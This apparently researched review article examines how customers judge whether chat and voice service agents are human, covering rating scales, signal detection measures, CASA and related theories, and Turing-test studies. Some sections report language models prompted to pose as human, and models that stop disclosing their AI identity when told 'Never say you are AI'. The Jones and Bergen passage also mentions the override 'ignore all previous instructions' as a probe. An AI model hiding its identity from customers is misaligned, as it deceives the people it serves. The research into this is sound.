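# Do people perceive customer-service AI agents as human, and does that judgement follow measured behaviour?

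## What does it mean to perceive a service agent as human, and how is it measured?

Companies now serve many of their customers with AI agents, software systems that converse by chat or phone. Human representatives still work in the same channels, and the two can look or sound much alike to customers. Researchers in psychology, marketing and human–computer interaction use the term "perceived humanness" for both whether people take an AI agent for a person and how humanlike they find it. They disagree about what causes these perceptions. The perceptions may depend on measurable features of the conversation, such as reply speed or tone of voice. Or they may depend on labels and prior expectations, so that the same conversation seems human to a customer who expects a person and mechanical to one who expects software.

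### One chat, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a customer opens a chat window on a retailer's website because a parcel has not arrived. An agent named Emma greets her, asks for the order number, pauses for eight seconds, apologises for the wait and gives her a new delivery date. The customer types "thanks so much, Emma" and closes the window.

If a researcher asks her whether Emma was a person or a program, her answer is an identity judgement. If the researcher asks how humanlike Emma seemed, on a scale from one to five, her answer is a human-likeness rating. Her unprompted thank-you is a different kind of evidence, which shows that she treated Emma socially, with the manners people use towards each other.

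A customer's belief about whether an agent is human, her rating of how human it seems, and her behaviour towards it can differ. She may be certain that Emma, the service agent, is software, rate her four out of five because the apology was well phrased, and thank her out of habit. Another customer may correctly believe he is dealing with a person, but rate that person two out of five for pasting in stock paragraphs. The first customer may also have had no view about Emma's identity until the researcher asked, because she was thinking about her parcel.

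Much confusion in this field comes from using one of these measures in place of another. High human-likeness ratings for an AI agent do not show that customers mistake it for a person, and neither does their saying "please" to it.

### Two kinds of measured behaviour

Measured behaviour is anything the AI agent or the customer does that researchers can record without asking for an opinion. The agent's behaviour includes the delay before each reply, the wording and length of its messages and, on the phone, its prosody (the pace, pauses, pitch and emphasis of speech). The customer's behaviour includes word counts, purchases, hang-ups and thanking the agent. The agent's behaviour is a possible cause of perceived humanness, and the customer's is a possible effect. Finding that customers write shorter messages to machines therefore doesn't show how they recognised them as machines.

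Any feature of the agent can be a cue, meaning that an observer may take it as a sign of a human or a machine. A log records an eight-second silence whether or not the customer noticed it, so the log alone cannot show that the silence worked as a cue. To show that, researchers have to vary the feature and see whether perceptions change, or at least compare the feature with perceptions across many conversations. Software now does some of the recording. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025) uses simulated users to converse with a language model, measures the model's humanlike behaviours automatically, and then checks those measurements against what people perceive. Other software scores how natural a whole conversation sounds.

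Customers' behaviour is an attractive measure because they can't adjust it for the researcher as easily as they can adjust an answer. In *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, a paper on how people perceive robots, Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) called observation of behaviour much more reliable than the alternatives and possibly objective, but added that many inner states never show in behaviour.

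Behaviour can also have more than one cause. *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* (Doyle, Edwards and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier findings that people use fewer fillers, simpler words and shorter utterances with machines than with each other. The usual explanation is that people expect machines to understand less, although researchers dispute how general this is. On that account, terse customers are adjusting to a limited listener, as many people also do with a foreign tourist, so their terseness is poor evidence about perceived humanness. Bodily measures have the same weakness. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* (2025) points out that heart rate and stress hormones rise when people perform in front of a committee of virtual characters, but also during demanding tasks with no social content.

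### Asking whether it was a human

The simplest measure is to ask customers after the conversation whether their partner was a human or a machine. This comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by being fooled. But the question also suggests a machine to customers who may never have considered it, and customers who have no idea must guess. Some researchers offer six answers, from "definitely computer" to "definitely human", which at least separates guesses from convictions.

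A larger problem is that researchers often report the share of machines that people took for human. This figure combines sensitivity, which is how well judges distinguish humans from machines, with response bias, which is how readily they answer "human" regardless of the truth. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, can separate the two if the judges have encountered both humans and machines.

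Let H be the share of humans that judges call human, and F the share of machines that they call human. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the point below which that proportion of the curve lies: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The theory assumes that every conversation gives the judge an impression of humanness, which is stronger on average for humans than for machines, though the two sets of impressions overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′, which is zero for a judge who cannot tell humans from machines. The judge answers "human" whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold, and c is the position of that threshold. A c of zero is neutral, a negative value means the judge leans towards answering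 "human", and a positive value means the judge leans towards "machine".

Take three invented groups of judges who each talk to equal numbers of humans and machines.

| Group | Humans called human (H) | Machines called human (F) | Correct answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 65% | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

For group A, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and c is −½ (0.84 + 0) = −0.42. For group B, d′ is 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 and c is −½ (0 − 0.84) = +0.42. The two groups are equally good at the task, but A takes half of the machines for human and B only a fifth. Suppose that A and B are the same customers before and after a year of news stories about chatbots. They have become more suspicious of everybody and now call half of the human representatives machines, but they are no better at telling the two apart. A company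 that tracked only its AI agent would see the share taken for human drop from 50% to 20%, and might wrongly conclude that customers had learned to spot it.

Groups A and C both judge machines to be human 50% of the time, but only group C is guessing. So a finding that half of customers took an AI agent for human does not show whether they could tell the difference. Results from a study that shows people only AI agents cannot settle this, because they do not include H.

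In this simple form, the formulas hold only if impressions of humans and of machines spread equally widely around their averages. They also break down when H or F is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite and researchers have to apply a correction. Still, even a rough d′ is more useful than the percentage of machines that passed.

In paired choice, the judge talks to one human and one machine, knows that there is one of each, and picks the human. This design controls for response bias, a general readiness to say "human", because the judge must say it exactly once. Guessing gives 50% correct. For a judge with the sensitivity of groups A and B, the theory predicts a correct choice in about 72% of pairs (the share of the normal curve below d′/√2). Percentages from paired choice therefore cannot be compared directly with those from the single question, even when the underlying ability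 is the same. Scores well below 50% mean that judges can hear or read a difference between the two partners but mistake the machine for the human.

Paired choice is unrealistic because customers are never shown two agents side by side and told to pick the human. The comparison also encourages people to notice details they would otherwise ignore. The result depends heavily on who the human is, such as a bored student volunteer or an experienced representative.

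### Scoring how human it seemed

Ratings ask for a degree. The best-known instrument is the set of questionnaires that Bartneck and colleagues proposed for robots in 2009, which researchers call Godspeed. Its anthropomorphism part (anthropomorphism being the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human) consists of five pairs of opposites, and the respondent marks a point from one to five between the two words of each pair:

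- fake / natural
- machinelike / humanlike
- unconscious / conscious
- artificial / lifelike
- moving rigidly / moving elegantly

The score is the average. Bartneck (2023), in *Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, reports that the series has been translated into 19 languages and describes it as among the most used in research on robots and artificial agents. Its wide use makes results easier to compare, though researchers at the University of Florida have their own humanness scale.

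The Godspeed anthropomorphism scale has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. People answer its five items consistently: Bartneck and colleagues reported a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, between 0.86 and 0.93, where 0.7 is the customary minimum. But consistency does not establish that the items measure what they are meant to. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, gives the series 23% on its checklist of good practice. Its reviewers found a report of reliability but no test of validity and no analysis of whether the items fall into the groups that the questionnaires assume. One pair, artificial/lifelike, appears under both anthropomorphism and animacy, the impression of being alive. An AI agent in a chat window does not move, so researchers who use the scale for text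 have to drop the item about moving rigidly or elegantly, or let people answer it as a metaphor.

A more fundamental doubt is whether "machinelike" and "humanlike" belong at opposite ends of one scale. Bartneck and colleagues defended the format by citing an earlier study in which ratings of human-likeness and machine-likeness had a correlation of −0.23. The correlation is negative, as expected, but it would be near −1 if the two were true opposites. A correlation this weak allows for things that seem both quite human and quite mechanical, as many service chatbots do.

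Doyle and colleagues give a further reason to distrust a single score. They had 21 people ask Siri, Alexa and a member of the research team the same nine questions, then describe in their own words how the three differed. The participants produced 266 pairs of contrasting terms, which the researchers sorted into eight themes. The largest theme, with 72 pairs, concerned the kind of knowledge the partner had, which was factual for the assistants and drawn from experience and opinion for the human. Other themes included interpersonal connection, the quality of the voice, and the partner's identity and role. Two AI agents could therefore receive the same average score for unrelated reasons, one for its voice and the other for how well it handled context.

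Social presence scales measure the feeling that a real social being is at the other end of a conversation. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) defines social presence as the experience of being present with a "real" person and having access to that person's thoughts and emotions. The idea began in research on telephones and video links, which treated social presence as a property of the medium, and some scales still reflect this. In *Exploring the effects of a non-interactive talking avatar on social presence*, a study of a shopping website, participants rated whether there was a sense of human contact, personalness, sociability, human warmth and human sensitivity "in the website". A page with good photographs and friendly copy could score fairly well on those items without any human or artificial agent. In other versions, participants rate the partner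 directly, for instance on how far it felt like an intelligent being. Researchers who compare social presence across studies need to check which version each study used.

### When the rater knows it is a machine

In many studies, and increasingly in real service, people know that they are dealing with software before they rate it. Disclosure means telling customers that they are dealing with an AI agent, and anyone who reads and believes the notice no longer has to judge whether the agent is human. Even so, the ratings do not fall to the bottom of the scale.

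In *Connect With Me*, Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues (2021) asked 58 people to chat with Replika for at least five minutes a day over two weeks. Replika is a companion app, not a service agent. The researchers had announced a study of "chatbot experience" and the app introduces itself as an AI friend, so participants were not deceived. At the end, they gave it an average of 2.55 out of 5 on the Godspeed anthropomorphism items and 5.11 out of 10 for social presence, both near the middle of the scale. The two scores correlated at 0.67, which suggests that people answer both partly from one general impression.

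When someone has no doubt about whether an agent is human, a score of 2.55 must reflect something other than partial belief. The respondent may be compromising, rating the agent above "machine" because its makers have plainly tried to make it seem human. Or she may be grading it against other software, so that a three means "good, for a chatbot". The score also averages items that differ in kind. "Fake or natural" can be read as a question about the quality of a performance, while "unconscious or conscious" sounds like a question about what the agent really is. Some studies also treat ratings of how friendly or sociable the agent was as traces of unconscious anthropomorphism, which seems a stretch, since people can call a form letter friendly.

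For these reasons, the level of a rating is of little use by itself. Differences between ratings are more informative. If two groups have the same knowledge and one agent scores higher, something about that agent caused the difference. If two groups rate the same agent and only their beliefs differ, any gap is an expectation effect, a change in ratings caused by what people heard or believed beforehand. Comparing ratings of two different agents confounds these effects if only one group of customers knew their agent was artificial. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, which covers health advice from openly artificial speakers, suggests why the two effects would interact: disclosure leaves the humanlike cues in place but may change how people interpret them.

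### Four theories

Most of the predictions that researchers test on AI agents come from four theories. The theories start from different measures, and some of the disagreement between them disappears once it is clear whether each one concerns what people believe about an agent, how they rate it or how they treat it.

The "computers are social actors" theory concerns how people treat computers rather than what they believe about them. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued from a long series of experiments that people respond to computers and television as they do to real people and places. For example, people are polite to computers and treat a computer with a female voice differently from one with a male voice. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) called these responses mindless, meaning that people apply social rules automatically even though they know the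 computer is not a person. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) tested whether people were instead responding to the programmer behind the machine. They gave everyone the same interaction but told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, and Sundar and Nass concluded that people ordinarily respond to the computer itself. For customer service, the theory predicts that customers will thank Emma whatever they believe about her, and that disclosing that she is an AI will change their manners very little.

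The evidence for the CASA ("computers are social actors") theory has weakened. In the founding 1994 experiment, a computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then evaluated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those using the same computer scored it higher (5.6 against 4.5, with ten students in each group), just as people are kinder to an interviewer who asks about himself. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found a score of 5.7 in both conditions. She suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, but also that people today may assume all computers share their data, and so have been polite to both. It is unclear whether any of this carries over to AI agents. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication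 with LLMs* cites the failed replication but still predicts that the theory will hold for language models, because they are newer and give richer social cues. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original experiments used single sessions with simple computers that kept no memory of the user.

A wider comparison suggests that the theory holds for only some of the ways people treat machines. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies, from customer service and many other settings, in which people dealt with a human or with a machine that performed equally well. People were about as willing to rely on a machine as on a human when doing so involved a risk (a gap of 0.02 standard deviations), but they behaved less generously towards machines (0.65) and credited them with much less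 capacity for intentional action (0.71).

The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, which the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007, explains why one person attributes more human qualities to an object than another person does. People know more about humans than about anything else, and they apply that knowledge to things that resemble humans enough to bring it to mind. They do so more when they need to explain or predict what the thing will do, and when they want company. Human-likeness ratings should therefore be higher when an agent has a human name, writes fluent sentences or behaves unpredictably, and when the customer is lonely. Christoforakos and colleagues found no support for the prediction about loneliness among Replika users, whose need to belong barely correlated with how humanlike they found the app (0.05) or with its social presence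 (0.02). This is a weak test, because the study covered only 58 people and a single, very humanlike chatbot, and the need to belong is not quite the same thing as loneliness.

The threshold model of social influence, which the psychologist Jim Blascovich developed for virtual reality, combines two factors, agency and behavioural realism. *Moral conformity in a digital world* defines agency as the extent to which people perceive a virtual character as representing a real person. Behavioural realism is how far the character acts as it would in the physical world. *Socially Anxious and Confident Men Interact with a Forward Virtual Woman* explains that the character influences people socially once the two factors together pass a threshold, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on the other. The threshold is low for automatic reactions and higher for deliberate ones. Applied to customer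 service, the model implies that disclosing that an agent is an AI should reduce customers' deliberate social responses but not their automatic ones, and that a sufficiently realistic agent could offset this reduction.

Earlier meta-analyses found that people report more social presence with characters they believe a human controls, but don't behave differently towards them. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* gives reason to doubt that pattern. In 19 of the 20 studies in one of those meta-analyses, the "human" was also a computer, and the researchers had lied to participants about it. If participants saw through the lie, both groups knew they were dealing with a machine, so we would expect them to behave the same way. The higher presence scores could then come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Few of the studies properly checked whether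 participants believed what they were told.

The uncanny valley is a theory about how much people like humanlike robots. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, feel revulsion when the likeness is just short of complete, and warm to them again as the last differences vanish. Mori was thinking of appearance and movement, so extending the theory to a voice on the phone, and even more so to text, requires separate evidence. If it does extend, an AI voice with flawless pronunciation and one misplaced pause could put callers off more than a plainly synthetic one. A study that compares one plain and one humanlike agent cannot detect this pattern, because doing so takes at least three levels of human likeness, one of them close to human. Researchers who do find that people dislike a nearly human agent also have to rule out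 another explanation, which Bartneck and colleagues mention alongside the uncanny valley. In this explanation, a humanlike exterior leads people to expect humanlike abilities, and they are disappointed when those abilities are missing.

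## Can customers in a text chat tell an AI agent from a human?

Customers are often unsure whether they are talking to a human or an AI. In March 2026 UK government researchers surveyed 503 adults, and 63% said they had been unsure at least once. According to *RealityTest* (2026), 284 of the 315 experiences respondents recalled (90%) were in customer service, most often with retailers and banks.

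Customers' reports of doubt don't show how often they were wrong, though. A customer who confidently took an AI agent for a person had no doubt to report, and one who wondered about Emma for a moment may have guessed right. To measure error, researchers have to know whether a human or an AI was replying, and then ask the customer which they thought it was.

### Customers asked after the chat

Lincoln Lu, Tom Kelleher and colleagues studied this using real retailers' live chats, in a paper published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in March 2022. They first built a scale for rating the humanness of both human representatives and software. The University of Florida's *Perceived Humanness of Online Chat Agents* lists its three components as anthropomorphism, social presence and "conversational human voice", meaning how natural and engaging a company's exchanges with customers are. Kelleher had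 begun studying conversational human voice more than a decade earlier, when company blogs started to replace stiff corporate prose. It is largely about style, so a high total score can mean that the replies were pleasant to read, that somebody seemed to be there, or both.

In the first study reported in the University of Florida's *Are you talking to a chatbot?*, 172 participants chatted with AI agents or human representatives of companies such as Express, Amazon and Best Buy. Of these participants, 63 (37%) misidentified their partner. Guessing would have produced about 86 errors, so participants could tell the difference to some extent, but not reliably.

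The 63 errors include both AI agents taken for human and human representatives taken for AI. If half of the participants had met each kind of partner, anywhere from zero to 73% (63 of 86) of those who met an AI agent could have taken it for human. The study also came out before ChatGPT, so its results are evidence about the retail chatbots of that time, which mostly chose among prepared replies. Current AI agents write their own.

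In the second study, which had 375 participants, people who found their chat partner more human trusted the company more, apparently because they thought it was investing in the relationship. As Kelleher puts it, customers conclude that "this company is actually trying". The link held for both AI agents and human representatives, so trust did not depend on which one the participant had actually talked to. The Institute for Public Relations, in a summary for practitioners, adds that participants who perceived their partner as a machine were less likely to trust it. However, these are associations between answers from the same people. A customer who already likes a shop may rate its chat as more human, and a quick solution to her problem could raise both ratings.

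A more recent study of real users reports the two errors separately, although it concerns health education, not customer service. *Human-Delivered Conversation Versus AI Chatbot Conversation in Increasing Heart Attack Knowledge* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of American women who texted about the symptoms of a heart attack. A cardiovascular nurse texted with 171 of them, and the other 92 texted with HeartBot, a program that identified the general intent of each message and sent a scripted reply. When the women were later asked whether they had texted with a human or an AI chatbot, 34% of HeartBot's users said a human and 26% of the nurse's group said a chatbot. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, with only a slight bias towards answering "human".

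Identity judgements and ratings also differed among HeartBot's 92 users. Of these, 54 called the conversation natural or very natural, but only 31 thought a human had written it. At least a quarter of the users therefore found the conversation natural while believing they were texting software.

The comparison between HeartBot and the nurse is loose. Kim and colleagues did not assign the women to groups at random, and they ran the nurse's conversations when ChatGPT was just becoming famous, about a year before HeartBot's. The nurse's conversations also averaged about 2,300 words, against 890 for HeartBot's, so the women who chatted with her had far more to judge by. The paper describes the nurse's part as a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which participants believe that software is replying while a person types the answers. If the women in her group did believe this at the start, three-quarters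 of them had changed their minds by the end.

### Judges who are looking for the machine

The chatbots in both studies were much simpler than a language model. Most of the evidence on language models comes from versions of the Turing test rather than from customer service. In these tests, a person exchanges text messages with one or two hidden partners solely to work out whether each one is a human or a machine.

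The largest test was an online game in which players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then said which it was. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) analysed the game's first month, when more than 1.5 million people made over ten million guesses. Players were right in 68% of games overall and in 73% of games with a human, but they mistook the bot for a human in 40% of games with a bot. These rates give a d′ of about 0.87, a little below the figure for HeartBot, although the HeartBot users had not been looking for a machine when they chatted.

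To disguise the bots, the developers gave each one a character with a name, an age and a job. Many bots used slang and made spelling mistakes, and some left the chat when a player insulted them. The software also delayed their replies to imitate typing. Players commented on spelling in 26,000 conversations with bots and identified the bot in only 55% of them, probably because they took a misspelt word as proof of a human. Many human players pretended to be bots for fun, which must have lowered the 73%.

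Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used the stricter paired-choice design. Each judge chatted with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. They played 1,023 games.

Some of the language models received only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human.

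| AI system | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | not applicable | 23% |

Participants judged GPT-4.5 to be human twice as often when it was given the persona. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The minimal prompt still told the model to pass for human, so the 36% rate without the persona doesn't measure how often people would mistake an ordinary assistant for a human.

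Judges with the sensitivity of the *Human or Not?* players should pick the real human in about 73% of pairs. Jones and Bergen's interrogators did so in only 27% of the games against GPT-4.5 with a persona, and picked the model in the other 73%. They evidently noticed a difference but misread it. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of a human and their own idea of an AI. A machine can fit the idea of a human better than a real person does, especially if only the machine has been told to act like a slangy nineteen-year-old. The same habit helped ELIZA, which some interrogators picked because it was sarcastic or unhelpful, with one writing "I don't think AI would be so rude".

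The interrogators mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. They most often cited linguistic style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%) as reasons for their verdicts. Interrogators who typed something bizarre or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" were the most accurate, but few did either. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy, so customers will probably not learn to spot AI agents just by encountering more of them.

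Longer conversations did not help interrogators identify the AI either. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations, in which participants exchanged nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked it as the human in 59% of games.

### Tests of newer models

In UC San Diego's article about the research, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A test from May 2026 suggests that newer models can work this out too. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked a language model for a prompt that would make it a credible imitator. The model wrote itself a persona, a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions.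 The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers, then gave the prompt to ChatGPT 5.2 and ran a three-party test in Finnish.

Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from, and its everyday form differs markedly from the written standard. But of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 picked the model and three were undecided. In 23 rounds a judge cited colloquial language as the mark of a human, and only two of those judgements were correct. Players of *Human or Not?* had made the same mistake about spelling three years earlier. With only 36 games, the result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from a third to nearly two-thirds.

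In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system the harder task of imitating a particular person. They built it from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on that author's friends and colleagues. When the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, these judges picked the system as the real author in seven of ten rounds. When it competed with the author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and there is little sign in them that knowing someone well helps a judge detect an imitation.

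A better model is not necessarily harder to detect. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a test with several people and several AI systems in one conversation, people's accuracy at telling AI from human showed no clear relation to model size and was highest against the largest model. The AI systems wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, but people detected the models that wrote much more about as well as those that wrote less.

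Other evidence suggests that the text of a conversation often contains differences a judge could use. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read pairs of finished dialogues and had to say which one was between two humans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right in 78% of pairs, so a judge who fails to find the human may be relying on the wrong cues. Language models are not always better judges than people, however, and did worse than them in the Turing Hotel test.

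In the 2026 results, people trying to identify the machine in a text chat did no better than chance when it was a recent language model with a suitable persona. They judged the model to be the human in 59% of games with GPT-5 and 44% with ChatGPT 5.2. Both figures are lower than GPT-4.5's 73%, but the tests used different models, languages and time limits, so the drop is not evidence that people are getting better at identifying the machine.

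### Why customers might be easier to fool

These percentages don't estimate how often customers mistake AI agents for people. Interrogators are trying to identify the machine, while customers are trying to get something done, such as a refund, so they notice and type different things. Customers hardly ever send nonsense or try to override an AI agent's instructions, which were the most successful tactics in Jones and Bergen's test. Even when people are asked to investigate, many don't ask directly. *RealityTest* gave 784 people an ambiguous conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the replies asked directly, and 37% contained no explicit probe. Customers aren't told to investigate, so they probably test their partners less, which should raise the share of AI agents that pass unnoticed.

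Human representatives also write differently from the people in these tests, who joked, complained and misspelt things as they pleased. Representatives write polite, correct sentences about delivery dates, often from a template, and an AI agent can produce much the same sentences. The narrow subject leaves little room for the small talk that interrogators relied on, and customers have little in common with the representative to ask about. Jones and Bergen suspect that their students did better than the Prolific volunteers partly because they shared a campus and could quiz each other about it. Customers should therefore mistake AI agents for humans, and human representatives for AI, more often than the interrogators did.

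### Why customers might be harder to fool

Other differences should lower the rate, starting with what customers believe before the chat begins. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that exactly one of their two partners was human, so the odds were even. A customer who opens a chat window may assume that software will answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence, shows how much this matters:

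odds of a human after the message = odds before × (how often humans write such a message ÷ how often AI agents do)

Suppose that Emma apologises in a way that is twice as common among human representatives as among AI agents. A customer who began with even odds that Emma is human should now put the odds at 2 to 1, a 67% chance. A customer who believes that software answers four chats in five began with odds of 1 to 4 and should now put them at 2 to 4, a 33% chance. They reach opposite conclusions even though they interpret the apology equally well, because prior odds affect response bias but not sensitivity. A customer who assumes that people still staff the chat would be more inclined to judge Emma human, so prior odds lower the rate of "human" judgements only where customers expect automation.

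The persona probably matters more. Companies rarely tell their AI agents to pose as human, and a good service manner makes an agent seem less human. In the Finnish test, ChatGPT 5.2 was prompted to avoid lists, constant friendly validation and understanding everything too quickly and perfectly. Many companies would want those habits in an AI agent that handles returns. If dropping the persona halved GPT-4.5's pass rate while the model was still trying to pass as human, an AI agent that isn't trying should pass even less often.

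Customers can also ask whether they are talking to an AI. In a Turing test this question is almost useless, because the prompt tells the model to claim to be human. *RealityTest* put direct questions about identity to 17 text models playing various roles, and the share of answers in which a model clearly disclosed that it was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. Models disclosed more often in service roles than in scams and other deceptive roles. With the added instruction "Never say you are AI", disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%, even among the models that had disclosed most often. A customer who asks will therefore often get a true answer, unless the company has told the model to hide that it is an AI.

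Some of these differences make an AI agent easier to recognise, and others make it harder. None of these studies measured the combined effect, which would require giving real customers an unlabelled AI agent built on a current language model and asking them afterwards what they had talked to. The nearest figure is the 34% for HeartBot, a scripted program that taught people about heart attacks.

Many companies tell customers in the first line of the chat that the agent is an AI. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of an AI sales agent on the websites of furniture shops, hotels, holiday rentals and beauty companies, the AI agent's greeting discloses that it is an AI, while the human chat shows the employee's first name. The study compares these two because they are the options a site can actually offer. *RealityTest* also points to laws in the European Union and California that require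 AI systems to disclose what they are. A clear label should reduce the share of AI agents taken for human more than any other difference, at least among customers who read it.

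## Can callers tell an AI voice from a human one?

A caller has more clues than a customer in a text chat. If the woman with the missing parcel phones the retailer instead, she can hear how long Emma takes to answer, which words Emma stresses and whether Emma breathes. These clues depend partly on how the company built its AI agent.

### How an AI agent talks on the phone

One of the two ways companies build AI phone agents is to connect several programs in a chain. One program detects that the caller has stopped talking, a speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. Each step adds a delay. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from a company that makes AI agents for calls to patients, puts detection and transcription at 150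 to 300 milliseconds, the language model at about 500, and text-to-speech at 100 to 200. The total is 750 to 1,000 milliseconds, before any delay on the line. People usually leave about 200 milliseconds between turns.

Cutting the delay can lead to interruptions. A program can't reliably detect that a caller has finished speaking until she has been silent for a while. Waiting for a long silence delays every reply, but a short wait makes the program cut in when she pauses halfway through an order number.

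A transcript also leaves out how the caller spoke. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), which presents a set of tests by the voice company Hume, gives the example of a bank's AI agent asking whether a customer recognises a suspicious payment. A firm "yes" and a hesitant "yes" mean different things but look the same in a transcript. A language model that receives only the text will answer both the same way. The text-to-speech program may then deliver an apology in the tone of a recorded announcement.

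The other way uses a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound with no transcript in between. Such a model could pick up the hesitation, reply sooner and even listen while it talks. But Hume found that some speech-to-speech models still relied mostly on the words and missed tone, pacing and hesitation. Voice models could also sound like different people within one conversation.

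Either design can get the timing of a conversation wrong. *TurnNat* (2026), a method for scoring timing automatically, builds on earlier tests of how systems handle pauses, interruptions and backchannels (the "mm-hm" that shows someone is listening). One study it cites found that how natural a delay sounds depends on context. Two seconds of silence may seem normal after a request to look up an order, but odd after "hello?".

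### A Turing test for voices

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first Turing test of systems that both listen and speak. They call all the systems "speech-to-speech", whatever their internal design, so their results do not show which of the two designs is easier to detect. The systems were general assistants such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, not customer-service products.

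Twenty-eight people talked to nine systems in a recording studio, in English or Chinese, for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. The speaker either opened with an opinion or waited while a facilitator read the system an instruction to play a human role, to stop it from introducing itself as an assistant. Some instructions also asked the system to sound more human. Three of the 18 standard openings were service situations, with the system as a supermarket assistant, food courier or taxi driver. The researchers discarded recordings in which a system said it was an AI.

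They mixed the remaining recordings with conversations between two humans and scripted conversations in which text-to-speech programs read both parts. Some of these scripts were light rewrites of real conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the others. In an online game, 397 people listened to recordings and decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. They had made 2,968 judgements by 15 September 2025. The table shows how often they answered "human".

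| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | not tested |
| Doubao Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan TurboS | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK Spark | not tested | 14% |
| Scripted text-to-speech (Nari Dia) | 38% | not tested |
| Scripted text-to-speech (Spark-TTS) | 26% | 37% |
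| Human | 87% | 70% |

All nine systems were judged human far less often than the human speakers were. The ranking of the systems is much less certain, because they averaged only about 60 judgements each. The 87% for English-speaking humans is also rough. The rate for humans in both languages combined was 70%, the same as for Chinese alone, so few of the judgements of human speakers can have been about English recordings.

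Listeners answered "human" 70% of the time for humans and 16% of the time for the nine systems, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 and a slight bias towards answering "machine". People who played *Human or Not?* by text had a much lower d′ of 0.87. For the scripted text-to-speech recordings, listeners answered "human" 36% of the time, and d′ drops to about 0.9. Synthetic voices were harder to detect when they read a natural script, which suggests that listeners recognised the nine systems partly by their choice of words and not only by their sound. The scripted recordings may also have been harder to judge because both speakers were synthetic, so listeners had no human voice for comparison.

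The listeners' task differed from a caller's in ways that could matter a great deal. They overheard a conversation and could not ask the second speaker anything. The researchers also evened out the pauses between speakers and removed many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, because most of the systems could not yet interrupt naturally. This made the comparison fairer but took away two of the cues a caller would have. An AI agent that always pauses for a second, or talks over people, should be easier to detect on a live call than in these recordings. Longer recordings did not make listeners significantly more accurate, though none lasted more than about a minute.

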